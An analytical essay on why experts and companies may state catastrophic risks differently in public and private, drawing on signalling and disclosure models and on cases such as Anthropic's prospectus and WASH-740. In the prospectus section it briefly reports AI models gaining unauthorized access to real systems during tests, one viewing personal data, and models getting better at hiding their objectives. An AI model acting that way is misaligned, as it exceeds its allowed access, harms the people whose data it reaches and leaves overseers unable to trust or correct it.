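*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) presents a related model in which the most respected experts are the most cautious. An expert recommends either a risky project or a safe alternative. If the risky project goes ahead, everyone sees whether it succeeds. If it doesn't go ahead, nobody learns what would have happened, and her reputation doesn't change. An expert who would gain as much from a success as she would lose from a failure recommends the project whenever its chance of success is above 50%. If she would lose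 three times as much from a failure as she would gain from a success, she recommends it only if that chance is at least 75%.

Lukyanov and Vlasova show that experts with stronger reputations require a higher chance of success before recommending a risky project, if failures become more damaging, relative to the benefit of successes, as reputation grows. They also give examples where this condition fails and the pattern can reverse. When the condition holds, an eminent engineer in this model errs towards stopping risky projects. If she advises against launching a spacecraft and the agency cancels the launch, nobody can show that it would have gone well. She therefore has a reason to overstate the danger, as long as people follow her advice.

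### Why rare disasters discourage warnings

Her incentives change if the project will go ahead whatever she says. Suppose everyone knows that a certain kind of disaster has a 10% chance of happening in a decade. An expert has evidence that is right 80% of the time, and it points to disaster. By Bayes' rule, her private estimate rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%.

Suppose an expert learns that the risk of a disaster has tripled, but the disaster still probably won't happen. Her audience would very much like to know about the increase. But if people will judge her by whether she predicted the outcome correctly, she does better to say that the disaster won't happen.

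In the version of Ottaviani and Sørensen's model with two outcomes and two possible signals, an expert can be honest only if her expected error rate is no higher than the probability of the less likely outcome. Her evidence must be right at least 90% of the time for a disaster with a 10% chance, and at least 99% of the time for one with a 1% chance. An expert who doesn't meet this condition says the same thing whatever she has found, so the audience learns nothing from her. The condition is hard to meet for catastrophic risks, because their prior probability is usually low and the evidence about them is far less accurate than the model requires.

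Laboratory evidence offers some support for this. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had subjects report on an uncertain outcome to evaluators, who then compared the report with what happened. As the theory predicts, subjects were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. By the same logic, people are less likely to report truthfully when everyone already expects a particular outcome.

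An obvious reply is that the expert should announce "31%" instead of a yes or a no. A decade without a disaster wouldn't refute that estimate, and a careful audience would know it. If two experts seem equally credible, and one puts the risk at 10% per decade and the other at 1%, they imply a 90% and a 99% chance of a quiet decade. After a quiet decade, the audience's confidence that the first expert is the one to trust should fall only from 50% to about 48%. After a disaster, it should rise to 91%. If 10% is the right figure, the first expert gains slightly on average, because the large but unlikely gain in credibility outweighs the small but likely loss.

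But many people aren't this careful. They treated Nate Silver's 29% chance of a Donald Trump win as a prediction that Trump would lose, and they would probably treat "a serious risk of disaster" as a prediction of disaster. If the true risk is 10% per decade, there is a 90% chance that after ten years they will think the warning was wrong. They may also think it was wrong if the disaster didn't happen because engineers took the warning seriously and fixed the problem.

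A catastrophe may also leave nobody to give the expert credit. If it kills everyone, her reputation never rises to 91%, and she can only live to see it slowly decline. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that someone compares the statement with the outcome. If that person exists only when the disaster doesn't happen, an expert who cares only about her reputation should always predict no disaster, however good her evidence is.

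Smaller disasters leave survivors who can investigate what experts said beforehand. An engineer who vouched for a reactor that later melts down may lose her career, whereas one who raises a false alarm may only be teased. If wrongly vouching for the reactor would hurt her ten times as much as a false alarm, she should raise the alarm whenever her private estimate of the risk of a meltdown is above 1/11, or about 9%. Concern for her reputation could then make her overstate the risk. The reputational argument for understatement is therefore strongest for human extinction and much weaker for the accidents that public inquiries investigate.

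### Forecasters who gain from standing out

The experts discussed so far try to look competent by staying close to what others expect, but forecasters who compete for attention have a reason to do the opposite. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists whose employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for publicity. The publicity goes to whoever gets the number right, and forecasters who announced the same number have to share it. This was based on real prizes such as *Business Week*'s profile, with a photograph, of the economist whose forecast for the previous year had come closest. Reporters had little reason to draw attention to the worst performers.

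If forecasters care only about publicity, they will make different predictions even when they hold the same beliefs, and the share making each prediction will match its probability. Suppose 100 commentators privately agree that a reactor accident has a 10% chance of happening this decade. Each must predict either an accident or none, and those who turn out to be right split the attention equally. Ten will predict an accident and 90 will predict none. Each of the ten has a 10% chance of splitting the attention ten ways, and each of the 90 has a 90% chance of splitting it 90 ways, so nobody gains by switching. The public sees a dispute, although the commentators all agree. If their predictions are taken literally, ten of them have overstated the risk by 90 percentage points and 90 have understated it by ten.

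Private information doesn't remove the incentive. Ottaviani and Sørensen also analyse a contest in which forecasters have different data and only the most accurate wins. A forecaster who moves away from the consensus is slightly less likely to be right, but will share the prize with fewer people if she is. With the same data and the same private estimate of four shutdowns, the engineer would announce about 4.5 in this contest but three to an unsuspecting audience if she wanted her data to look good.

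Experts who know how good they are may exaggerate to look competent. Better evidence moves a forecaster further from the consensus, so bold forecasts are a sign of ability. Concern for reputation can therefore push an estimate toward the consensus or away from it, depending on what the expert knows about her own ability. The theory is hard to refute because it allows for both and outsiders can rarely observe what the expert knows.

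Contests also need an outcome to determine the winner. An expert can't be rewarded after extinction for having predicted it, so contest theory gives her no reason to predict it. Producers and reporters do reward striking predictions before anyone knows whether they are true, so an expert might exaggerate to get on television. But that reward doesn't depend on being right, so these models, which assume that exaggerating too much loses the contest, don't predict how much she would exaggerate.

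### What professional forecasters do

Most of the field evidence comes from economists and stock analysts, who publish numbers that anyone can later check. Laster and colleagues compared twenty years of US growth forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a monthly newsletter, after sorting the forecasters into six groups by type of employer. Economists at banks and industrial corporations, who mainly need to be accurate, stayed closest to the consensus. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, strayed furthest from it, even though the consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster. Mitchell and Pearce, in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, found evidence of the same difference between independents and financial institutions in a *Wall Street Journal* panel.

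The evidence on age and experience is less consistent. Lamont, in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, studied the *Business Week* survey and found that forecasters became more radical, and less accurate, as they grew older and more established. That fits the idea that people with secure reputations can risk standing out, or that they know their own ability and want to show it. It is harder to reconcile with the cautious senior experts Lukyanov and Vlasova describe, although recommending a project differs from forecasting growth. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, used a different survey, which doesn't publish forecasters' names, and got results that contradicted Lamont's. Stark suggested that a difference in the surveys' methods might explain the conflict.

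Inexperienced stock analysts seem to stay closer to the consensus than experienced ones, as one would expect if they still have reputations to earn. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Kubik, Solomon and Hong, 1999) tested whether this herding varies with career concerns, and Marinovic and colleagues cite it among the evidence that inexperienced analysts herd more. But they describe the evidence on whether analysts herd overall as mixed, and two of the studies they review found that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus.

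Marinovic and colleagues also estimated the size of the distortion, using 1,318 growth forecasts that *Business Week* published for the years 1972 to 2004. An honest forecaster would have given her private information a weight of 0.13 and the general expectation the rest, but forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27. If people generally expected growth of 3% and a forecaster's own evidence pointed to 7%, her honest forecast would have been about 3.5%, but she would have announced about 4.1%. They estimated that competition explained nearly all of the distortion, and their results were consistent with concern for reputation playing no part.

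These figures are weaker evidence of a gap between public and private estimates than they appear. Nobody observed what the forecasters privately believed, and Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that sincere overconfidence would produce the same pattern. They also assume that all the forecasters started from the same general expectation, and if that is wrong, their estimate of the exaggeration may be too high. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues also found that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news, but explained it with a psychological model of how people form beliefs. If they are right, the forecasters believed their exaggerated numbers, so their public and private estimates were the same.

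The differences between employers are harder to explain by psychology alone, which gives no reason for independents to overreact more than bank economists do. But bolder people may choose to work for themselves, so those differences don't settle the question either.

Findings about growth forecasts are also unlikely to carry over to catastrophes, because experts on catastrophes cannot build a reputation on their forecasting record. A growth forecaster gets a score every year and may have 30 of them by the end of her career. An expert who correctly puts the risk of a disaster at 10% per decade has a 66% chance of working for forty years without seeing one. If a careful audience initially thought her figure and a rival's 1% equally likely to be right, it would take about 240 years without a disaster for the audience to favour the rival's figure by ten to one.

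When experts have no track record, audiences have to judge them by other signs, such as whether they sound like other experts. Marinovic and colleagues point out that if the outcome never became known, forecasters who cared only about their reputation would repeat the general expectation. They also cite studies in which analysts herded more when the horizon was longer and the environment more uncertain, conditions that also apply to catastrophe forecasts. The growth forecasts therefore don't show that experts on catastrophe exaggerate. Those who want to look competent probably herd more than economists do, though those who want attention may still exaggerate.

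Herding can raise or lower an expert's public estimate, because experts herd towards the views of the people whose opinion they care about. A researcher who privately puts the risk of extinction at 1% but works among people who say 20% has a reason to give a higher figure in public. Herding towards lower estimates is one possible reason why Geoffrey Hinton's public figure is lower than his personal one.

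## One statement heard by several audiences

The experts described so far each speak to one audience, but a company that talks about a dangerous technology usually can't separate its audiences. Regulators, investors and customers all read the same newspapers, and the company may want each of them to believe something different. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) show in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that a second listener can make a speaker honest who would have lied to either listener alone, but can also stop a speaker from telling the truth to someone she would have been honest with in private.

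### How a second listener changes honesty

Suppose an established reactor company knows whether the risk from its type of reactor is high or low. A regulator will impose strict rules if she believes the risk is high, and an investor will put in money if he believes it is low. Neither can check what the company tells them.

The company wants strict rules whether the risk is high or low, because they keep new competitors out. The rules are worth 1 to the company if the risk is low and 3 if it is high, because they may then also prevent an accident at a careless rival that would ruin the whole industry. The company also wants the investor's money in both cases. The money is worth 3 if the reactors are safe but only 1 if they are dangerous, since the project may well fail even with the money. The table shows what the company gains when an audience believes the truth rather than the opposite.

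| True risk | Gain with the regulator | Gain with the investor | Gain with both at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Low | −1 | 3 | 2 |

In private, the company would tell the regulator "high" and the investor "low", whatever the actual risk. Both know this, so neither learns anything. In public, the company has to tell them the same thing. If the risk is high and it says "low", it gets money worth 1 but gives up rules worth 3. If the risk is low and it says "high", it gets rules worth 1 but gives up money worth 3. It loses more than it gains by lying in either case, so both audiences can believe the public statement.

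Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. One of their examples is a firm that wants bond-raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor. The result holds only if the temptations roughly balance. If the money were worth 4 to a company with dangerous reactors, the total in the top row would be 3 − 4 = −1, and the company would say "low" in public whatever it knew.

A second audience can also make a company lie when it would otherwise tell the truth. Suppose the regulator sends helpful inspectors to dangerous reactors and leaves safe ones alone, so that the company gains 1 whenever she knows the truth and would tell her in private. But suppose the investor's money is worth 3 to a company with dangerous reactors, which needs it for repairs, and 1 to a company with safe ones. In the table, the company's gain from telling him the truth would then be −3 if its reactors are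 dangerous and 1 if they are safe, and the totals for a public statement would be −2 and 2. A company with dangerous reactors would now say "low" in public, so the regulator could no longer believe that word either.

Farrell and Gibbons expect the company in this case to tell the regulator privately and leave the investor uninformed. A regulator may therefore learn nothing unless the company can tell it things it doesn't tell everyone else. This is a decent argument for confidential safety reporting, though it depends on the company wanting the regulator to know the truth. If the money were worth only 0.5 to the company with dangerous reactors, the totals would be 0.5 and 2, and the company would be honest in public with both the regulator and the investor.

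In this model, a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately is always honest when addressing them together. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that this result can fail when the speaker has three possible types instead of two. Private talk can then be informative even though no public statement is credible.

The company may also prefer to say nothing, even when people would believe it. Suppose that, in the table, the regulator hears no news and imposes strict rules as a precaution, while the investor pays because he is an optimist. By staying silent, the company gets both the rules and the money, which together are worth 4 whether the risk is high or low. An honest public statement would lose it one of them and leave it with 3. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion, who keeps both from leaving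 by staying "inscrutable". A company with cautious regulators and hopeful investors has the same reason to keep its statements about risk vague.

There is less laboratory evidence on statements to several audiences than on statements to one. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov ran games with one sender and more than one receiver. Senders conveyed more information when the theory allowed an honest equilibrium than when it allowed only equilibria in which messages carry no information. Adding a second receiver also clearly changed communication between the sender and the first.

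### Public statements with private details

Real companies publish a statement and then talk to some people privately. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, studied this combination by adding a second receiver to Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the truth can be any number between 0 and 1. In their version, the expert wants the level of precaution to match the truth, and each audience wants a fixed amount more or less precaution than the expert does.

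An expert who speaks only in public and cares equally about both audiences behaves as if she faced one listener with the average of their biases. Suppose campaigners want 0.5 more precaution than she does and an industry association wants 0.5 less. Either bias alone is far too large for private talk to be credible, but the average is zero, so she can announce the exact truth to both. If the association instead agreed with her completely, the average would be 0.25, which is just large enough to make every public statement uninformative. In private, she could then tell the association the exact truth but could not tell the campaigners anything useful.

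Goltsman and Pavlov show that an expert can do better by combining public and private statements than by using only one kind. Suppose a safety inspector agrees with the expert, while people living near the plant want 0.25 more precaution than the expert does. The expert publicly announces "low" if the true value is below about 0.73 and "high" if it is above. After "high", she also tells the inspector the exact value in private, but after "low" she gives neither audience more detail. Her average loss is about 0.129, slightly less than the 0.135 from speaking only in public or the 0.146 from speaking only in private.

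She withholds detail after "low", even though the inspector wants exactly what she wants, because the private detail is her reward for saying "high". Near the boundary, "high" makes the residents demand more precaution than she would like, but she accepts this because she can then give the inspector the exact figure. If she always gave the inspector that figure, only the residents' reaction would affect her choice of public statement, and their bias is too large for them to believe her.

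The expert's private figure is more precise than her public one, but it always lies within the range she announced. This isn't what people usually have in mind when they accuse experts of hiding something. An expert who says "low" to the residents and "0.9" to the inspector doesn't fit the pattern. So if AI executives speak in generalities to reporters and give colleagues a number, the first thing to check is whether the number contradicts the general statement or only makes it more precise.

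### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering. Its audience was unusually mixed for a statement on AI risk. Investors had to decide whether to buy shares, while politicians, competitors and the company's own researchers could read the same text.

Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) gives the sentence in full. The sentence includes no probability or date, and it leaves open whether the company's managers share the concerns.

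*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger's estimate is similar, at more than 10% within a decade. Concerns raised "within our organization" is an odd description of an estimate by the chief executive.

Anthropic was also vague about how much a disaster would cost. According to Nolan, it warned that even the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It was much more exact about money it owes, including the $750 billion in computing commitments that Mills (2026) mentions in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The difference could be innocent, since the price is written in a contract and nobody can look up the probability of extinction. But Anthropic could have printed Amodei's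 range as his opinion.

The sentence in the prospectus doesn't contradict Amodei's range. But someone who reads only the prospectus may come away with an estimate much lower than 10%, because people expect such documents to list remote dangers.

Several commentators thought the prospectus unusually frank. Mills called it "an unusually candid warning", and Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), which covered a draft in September, described the warning as extraordinary from a company hoping to profit from the same technology. Much of the coverage focused on the length of the risk section. Nolan counted about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's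 filing. Mills puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600.

Length is a poor measure of candour. The same comparison puts Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, at 50,400 words, though its technology is not widely seen as a catastrophic risk. Specific unfavourable details are better evidence, because a company that only wanted to reassure investors would leave them out if it could. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access and then looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic also admitted that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions may decline as a result.

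Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reached the opposite conclusion. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he complained that existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice" and that Anthropic treats most problems with controlling its models as ordinary business problems. He thought the company was trying to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it played down the danger "quite a lot" and also played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Playing down that willingness seems aimed at investors, who would pay for the sacrifices.

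Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, makes the related complaint that Anthropic described rogue agents and lost jobs as risks to itself and said little about how its products could harm everyone else. A prospectus is meant to describe risks to the company, so this is a better criticism of relying on prospectuses than of this one. A severe harm might get less space than a mild one if only the mild one could lead to a lawsuit against the company.

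Mills and Mowshowitz disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic's prospectus is frank compared with other companies' prospectuses but muted compared with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Only the comparison with its own people bears on whether public and private estimates differ, and Mowshowitz has the stronger argument there.

### Which audiences the warning could cost

The two-audience model treats all public statements alike, so it can't explain why a company's chief executive is more exact in one of them than the company is in another. In the model, a company with cautious regulators and hopeful investors does best by staying vague, which fits the muted wording of the prospectus. But an investor can read Amodei's range in *Fortune* on the same day as the prospectus, so leaving it out of the prospectus doesn't hide it from him.

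Investors may also not be an audience for this warning. Farrell and Gibbons set aside any listener whose best action is the same whatever the truth is, because the speaker needn't worry about her reaction. An investor choosing between shares in Anthropic and a supermarket chain is in roughly this position when the risk is extinction, which would make both worthless. But an accident that killed a thousand people could bankrupt Anthropic and leave the supermarkets open, so the risk of one could change her choice. If investors reason this way, a company loses little of their support by warning of extinction and a good deal by admitting that a medium-sized disaster is likely.

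The sale fits this idea. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November, raising $81.3 billion, and that the shares closed 17% higher on their first day of trading. This is weak evidence, because investors had known Amodei's views for years and nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warning.

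Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety, which politicians also hear, "could subject us to heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company thought this might include investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic added that it has spoken out on AI policy and expects to keep doing so.

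The reactor company in the example gained by alarming its regulator. Anthropic describes the opposite situation, in which a government may punish it for raising the alarm, giving it a reason to understate the risk. Critics who call its warnings marketing think it has a reason to overstate the risk when speaking to customers. If both are right, the company has opposing incentives when it speaks publicly, and Farrell and Gibbons find that public statements can be honest under those conditions. Whether they are depends on the size of each incentive, and nobody outside the company can put numbers on them.

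### What securities liability does to the wording

Farrell and Gibbons discuss a case that looks like talk to two audiences but isn't cheap talk. During the inflation of the 1970s, many American firms kept an accounting method that raised both their reported profits and their tax bills, perhaps to impress the stock market. But the tax bill depended on the reported figure, whether or not the tax office believed it.

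The wording of a prospectus can also cost a company money, whatever readers believe. Under American law, people who buy the shares can sue if the document misstates or omits an important fact, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. An interview carries much less of this risk, which helps explain why Amodei can give a range in an interview while the company writes "could" in its prospectus.

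Liability encourages disclosure, because a company that never mentioned a danger can be sued if the danger materialises. Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) counts 51 AI-related class actions since 2020. In 33 of them, investors alleged that a company had exaggerated its AI. Other suits accused companies of hiding risks, including several in which investors alleged that a firm had presented a problem as hypothetical after it had happened. Anthropic's prospectus describes its security-test incidents as events that happened, which is what a lawyer who had read those complaints would want.

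Having several audiences also encourages caution. Before the filing appeared, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out that a blunt description of the danger would give "every plaintiff's lawyer, short seller and hostile senator" a signed admission. A bland description would also be a problem, because Hubinger had just said otherwise under his own name. Anthropic seems to have worried about being too blunt, since Chakravorti found that it had warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation".

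The wording about concerns "within our organization" acknowledges what employees have said without agreeing with them, which makes it hard to accuse the company of concealing their concerns. State of AI had predicted that Anthropic would describe extinction risk as regulatory exposure, reputational damage and legal liability. That was about right for most of the risk section, but Anthropic also referred plainly to "existential risks to humanity", a phrase already in the draft that Reuters described in September.

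Together, these pressures make the safest prospectus one that lists every danger anyone can think of without estimating how likely any of them is. A buyer who loses money can complain that the company never mentioned a danger, while few buyers sue because a company warned them too much. It is much harder to complain that the company mentioned a danger but gave no probability, and a published probability would give lawyers something new to compare with internal messages.

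Under those incentives, a company whose managers privately put the risk of extinction at 0.1% could write the same sentence as one whose managers put it at 25%. This is called pooling, and it can make remote dangers look more serious as well as make serious ones look more remote. Anthropic's sentence is still a little informative because it is new, and Mills describes the company as the first in modern history to go to such extremes. If AI companies with less worried managers copy the sentence into their own prospectuses, investors will soon learn almost nothing from it about what anyone believes.

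### Sam Altman in 2015 and 2023

In February 2015, Sam Altman was running the start-up investor Y Combinator and had not yet helped found OpenAI. He wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

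Altman testified under oath before a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, as OpenAI's chief executive. Senator Richard Blumenthal read that sentence back to him, suggested he might have had the effect on jobs in mind, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then told the senators he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. When pressed, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong." He didn't mention extinction in either answer.

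Sam Altman appears to have softened his message once he had a company to protect. In 2015, little depended on how anyone took his blog post. By 2023, his listeners included lawmakers who could regulate OpenAI and customers and investors who could leave it. He gave his Senate testimony that year under oath, but an oath works rather like securities liability in that it punishes false statements, and his mild warning that AI could go "quite wrong" wasn't false.

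The case has some weaknesses. Altman made the two statements eight years apart and may have changed his mind in between. Blumenthal also offered him the easier question about jobs, so the senator is partly to blame for the first answer. At the same hearing, Altman proposed that the government license powerful models and test whether they can copy themselves and escape, which he would be unlikely to propose if he wanted the senators to think the risk was small.

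Two weeks later, he signed a one-sentence public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The senators could read it too, so if he had been hiding his fear of extinction from them, he didn't hide it for long. He may have chosen his words at the hearing more because of how "extinction" would sound in that room than to keep lawmakers from knowing what he thought.

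## Withholding evidence that others could check

The senators who questioned Altman had only his words to go on, because nobody can inspect another person's fears. A company can also withhold a test record, but if it releases the record, anyone can see what the test found. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, even a purely selfish company will publish almost all its records, not just the good ones, because it gains nothing by hiding the bad ones.

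Sanford Grossman made the argument in *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality*, and Paul Milgrom in *Good news and bad news*. Suppose an inspector has given every reactor a safety grade from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest and all grades are equally common. Each firm knows its reactor's grade and wants the public to think the reactor is as safe as possible. It can publish the inspector's certificate or say nothing.

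If every firm kept quiet, the public would assume the average grade, 3. Firms with a 4 or 5 look better if they publish, so they do. The public then knows that a quiet firm has a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so firms with a 3 publish as well. The remaining grades, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so firms with a 2 publish too. Only firms with a 1 stay quiet, and the public can infer their grade from their silence. Economists call this process unravelling, and it happens even if firms have no legal or moral reason to disclose.

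The argument depends on four premises. Firms must be unable to fake a certificate, since otherwise a firm with a 1 would show a 5 and people could learn nothing from the certificate. The public must know that the firm holds a certificate, or silence might only mean that it has nothing to show. People must also be sceptical of silence and ask why a firm with a good grade would hide it. Finally, they must know which way the firm wants to sway them, a premise that is easy to overlook because the answer is so obvious for a reactor company.

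### Firms that may have nothing to show

Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), dropped the premise that the public knows the firm has evidence. Suppose inspectors have visited only half of the reactors, and a firm without a certificate can't prove that it has none. Out of 100 firms, 50 have no certificate, and their reactors average 3. The other 50 include ten firms with each grade. If the 1s and 2s keep quiet, the average grade among all 70 quiet firms is

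(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 = 2.57.

A firm with a 2 stays silent because it would rather have the public believe 2.57, while a firm with a 3 publishes. This is an equilibrium, so the unravelling stops there.

The public's estimate of 2.57 is correct on average for quiet firms, but wrong for particular ones. A quiet firm with a grade of 1 looks more than one and a half grades safer than it knows it is, while the 50 firms that have no evidence to show look slightly worse than they should.

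Now suppose inspectors have visited 90% of the reactors. If only firms with a 1 keep quiet, the 28 quiet firms (10 without a certificate and 18 with a 1) have an average grade of 1.71, so a firm with a 2 now does better by publishing. The number of firms hiding a certificate barely falls, from 20 to 18, because far more firms have one to hide. But silence helps those 18 much less than it did.

Silence about a risk should therefore worry people more when the speaker is more likely to have checked for it. A leading AI company that says nothing about whether its model could help someone build a weapon has almost certainly checked, while a start-up that says nothing may never have done so.

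Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) gave another reason firms keep quiet: publishing can harm a firm, for example by informing its competitors. Suppose safety runs from 0 to 10 with every value equally likely, every firm knows its own value, and publishing hurts a firm as much as losing one point in the public's opinion. Every firm below 2 then keeps quiet, and the public assumes a silent firm's safety is 1, the average for that group. A firm at exactly 2 ends up with 1 whether it publishes or not. If publishing does twice as much harm, every firm below 4 keeps quiet. Because publishing would hurt safe firms too, the least safe firms can keep quiet without the public assuming the worst about them.

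Unravelling can also fail because the audience doesn't know what the silent party wants. A campaign group that wants reactors closed would publish the 1s and 2s and withhold the 4s and 5s. If the public thinks a silent party is equally likely to be like the company or like the campaigners, the hidden grades average 3, and the public learns nothing from silence, even if everyone holds a certificate. AI companies are in a similar position. Someone who suspects them of using danger as advertising could take a missing test result to mean that the test found little danger.

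### Choosing which tests to run

A firm that must publish every result can still choose what to test. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this kind of choice in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). It can sway the regulator from the first example, who considers accident risks of 2% and 20% equally likely and grants a licence only if his estimate is below 10%. This time the firm doesn't know its design's risk either.

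A perfect test would win a licence for half of all designs. Suppose the firm instead picks a lenient test, which every safe design passes and three quarters of dangerous designs pass too. Out of 200 designs, 100 safe ones and 75 dangerous ones pass, so after a pass the regulator's estimate is

(100 × 2% + 75 × 20%) / 175 = 9.7%.

He grants the licence. He knows exactly how lenient the test is, and 175 of the 200 designs still get through.

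In this example, the firm's public and private estimates after a pass are both 9.7%, because nobody ran the test that would have distinguished the safe designs from the dangerous ones. A journalist who obtained every internal memo would find nothing that contradicted the press release, so comparing experts' public and private statements can't detect this problem.

The result holds only if the firm commits to one test and publishes the outcome, whatever it is. If the firm can run ten tests quietly and publish only the best, the public again doesn't know what evidence it has, as in Dye's model. A register of planned tests would help with this, as clinical trial registers do in medicine, but the firm could still register a lenient test.

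Weak tests are fairly common in AI safety. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of its staff. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey was little evidence for it, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a reassuring "no" instead of treating the silence sceptically. METR relied instead on later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A company might choose a survey like this because it wanted reassurance or because it was in a hurry.

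### How people read silence

Experiments can test whether people are sceptical enough for unravelling to work. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) showed senders a number from 1 to 5. Senders could show it to a receiver or withhold it, but they couldn't lie. Senders earned more when the receiver guessed high, and receivers earned more when they guessed correctly.

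Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones because they expected receivers who saw no number to guess too high. How much they withheld depended heavily on these expectations, which were accurate on average. Many receivers did overestimate the hidden numbers, unless they received repeated feedback.

This failure does more damage than the one Dye described. Suppose every reactor firm holds a certificate, but the public assumes that any firm that stays silent has a grade of 2.5. Firms with grades of 1 and 2 stay silent. Their average grade is 1.5, so the public thinks their reactors are, on average, a full grade safer than they are, and its errors no longer cancel out. A column on disclosure at VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

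Diners may learn to be sceptical of restaurants with no hygiene grade in the window, because they eventually find out what such places are like. The public gets almost no feedback about reactor meltdowns, and none about extinction. If feedback is what makes people sceptical, they will be least sceptical of silence about the most serious risks.

### A reactor study and an oil company's projections

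In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of reactor accidents known as WASH-740. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a congressional committee had requested it for a pending law on accident liability. The study's worst case was up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* also gives figures from a 1964–65 update: 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion. The number of deaths rose partly because the update assumed much larger reactors.

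The Commission didn't publish the update. It told Congress in 1965 that the damage could be substantially greater than in the earlier study, but it didn't give the new figures. The documents came out only in 1973, after critics invoked the Freedom of Information Act. Until then, the estimate available to the public was the one from 1957. The premise that the audience knows the evidence exists failed here, because most people had never heard of the update and so couldn't be suspicious that it was missing.

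The Commission did have a respectable argument for keeping quiet, because a figure of 45,000 deaths with no probability attached could easily frighten people more than the facts justified. Its study described how bad an accident could be, but nobody could say how likely one was. A reactor safety committee had noted in 1950 that it would be reassuring to show that the probability of a disaster was one in a million. According to the American Nuclear Society, General Electric tried to estimate probabilities for its reactors but failed because it had too little operating experience and computing power.

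But the 1957 study also lacked a proper probability, and the Commission published it. It applied the same standard of evidence differently to the smaller number and the larger one, which suggests that the size of the number mattered. A kinder explanation is that the Commission had learned from the alarm and protests over the first study. Either way, the published and unpublished estimates differed on how severe an accident could be. The calculation doesn't establish what the commissioners believed, since people inside an agency can disagree.

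In 2015 journalists found company memos showing that Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could cause warming with "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) later compared the company scientists' projections with the temperatures that followed. In a conference abstract on the same work, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) report that most of the projections were accurate and at least as good as those of independent academic and government models. The company's scientists had also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted when human-caused warming would first be detectable.

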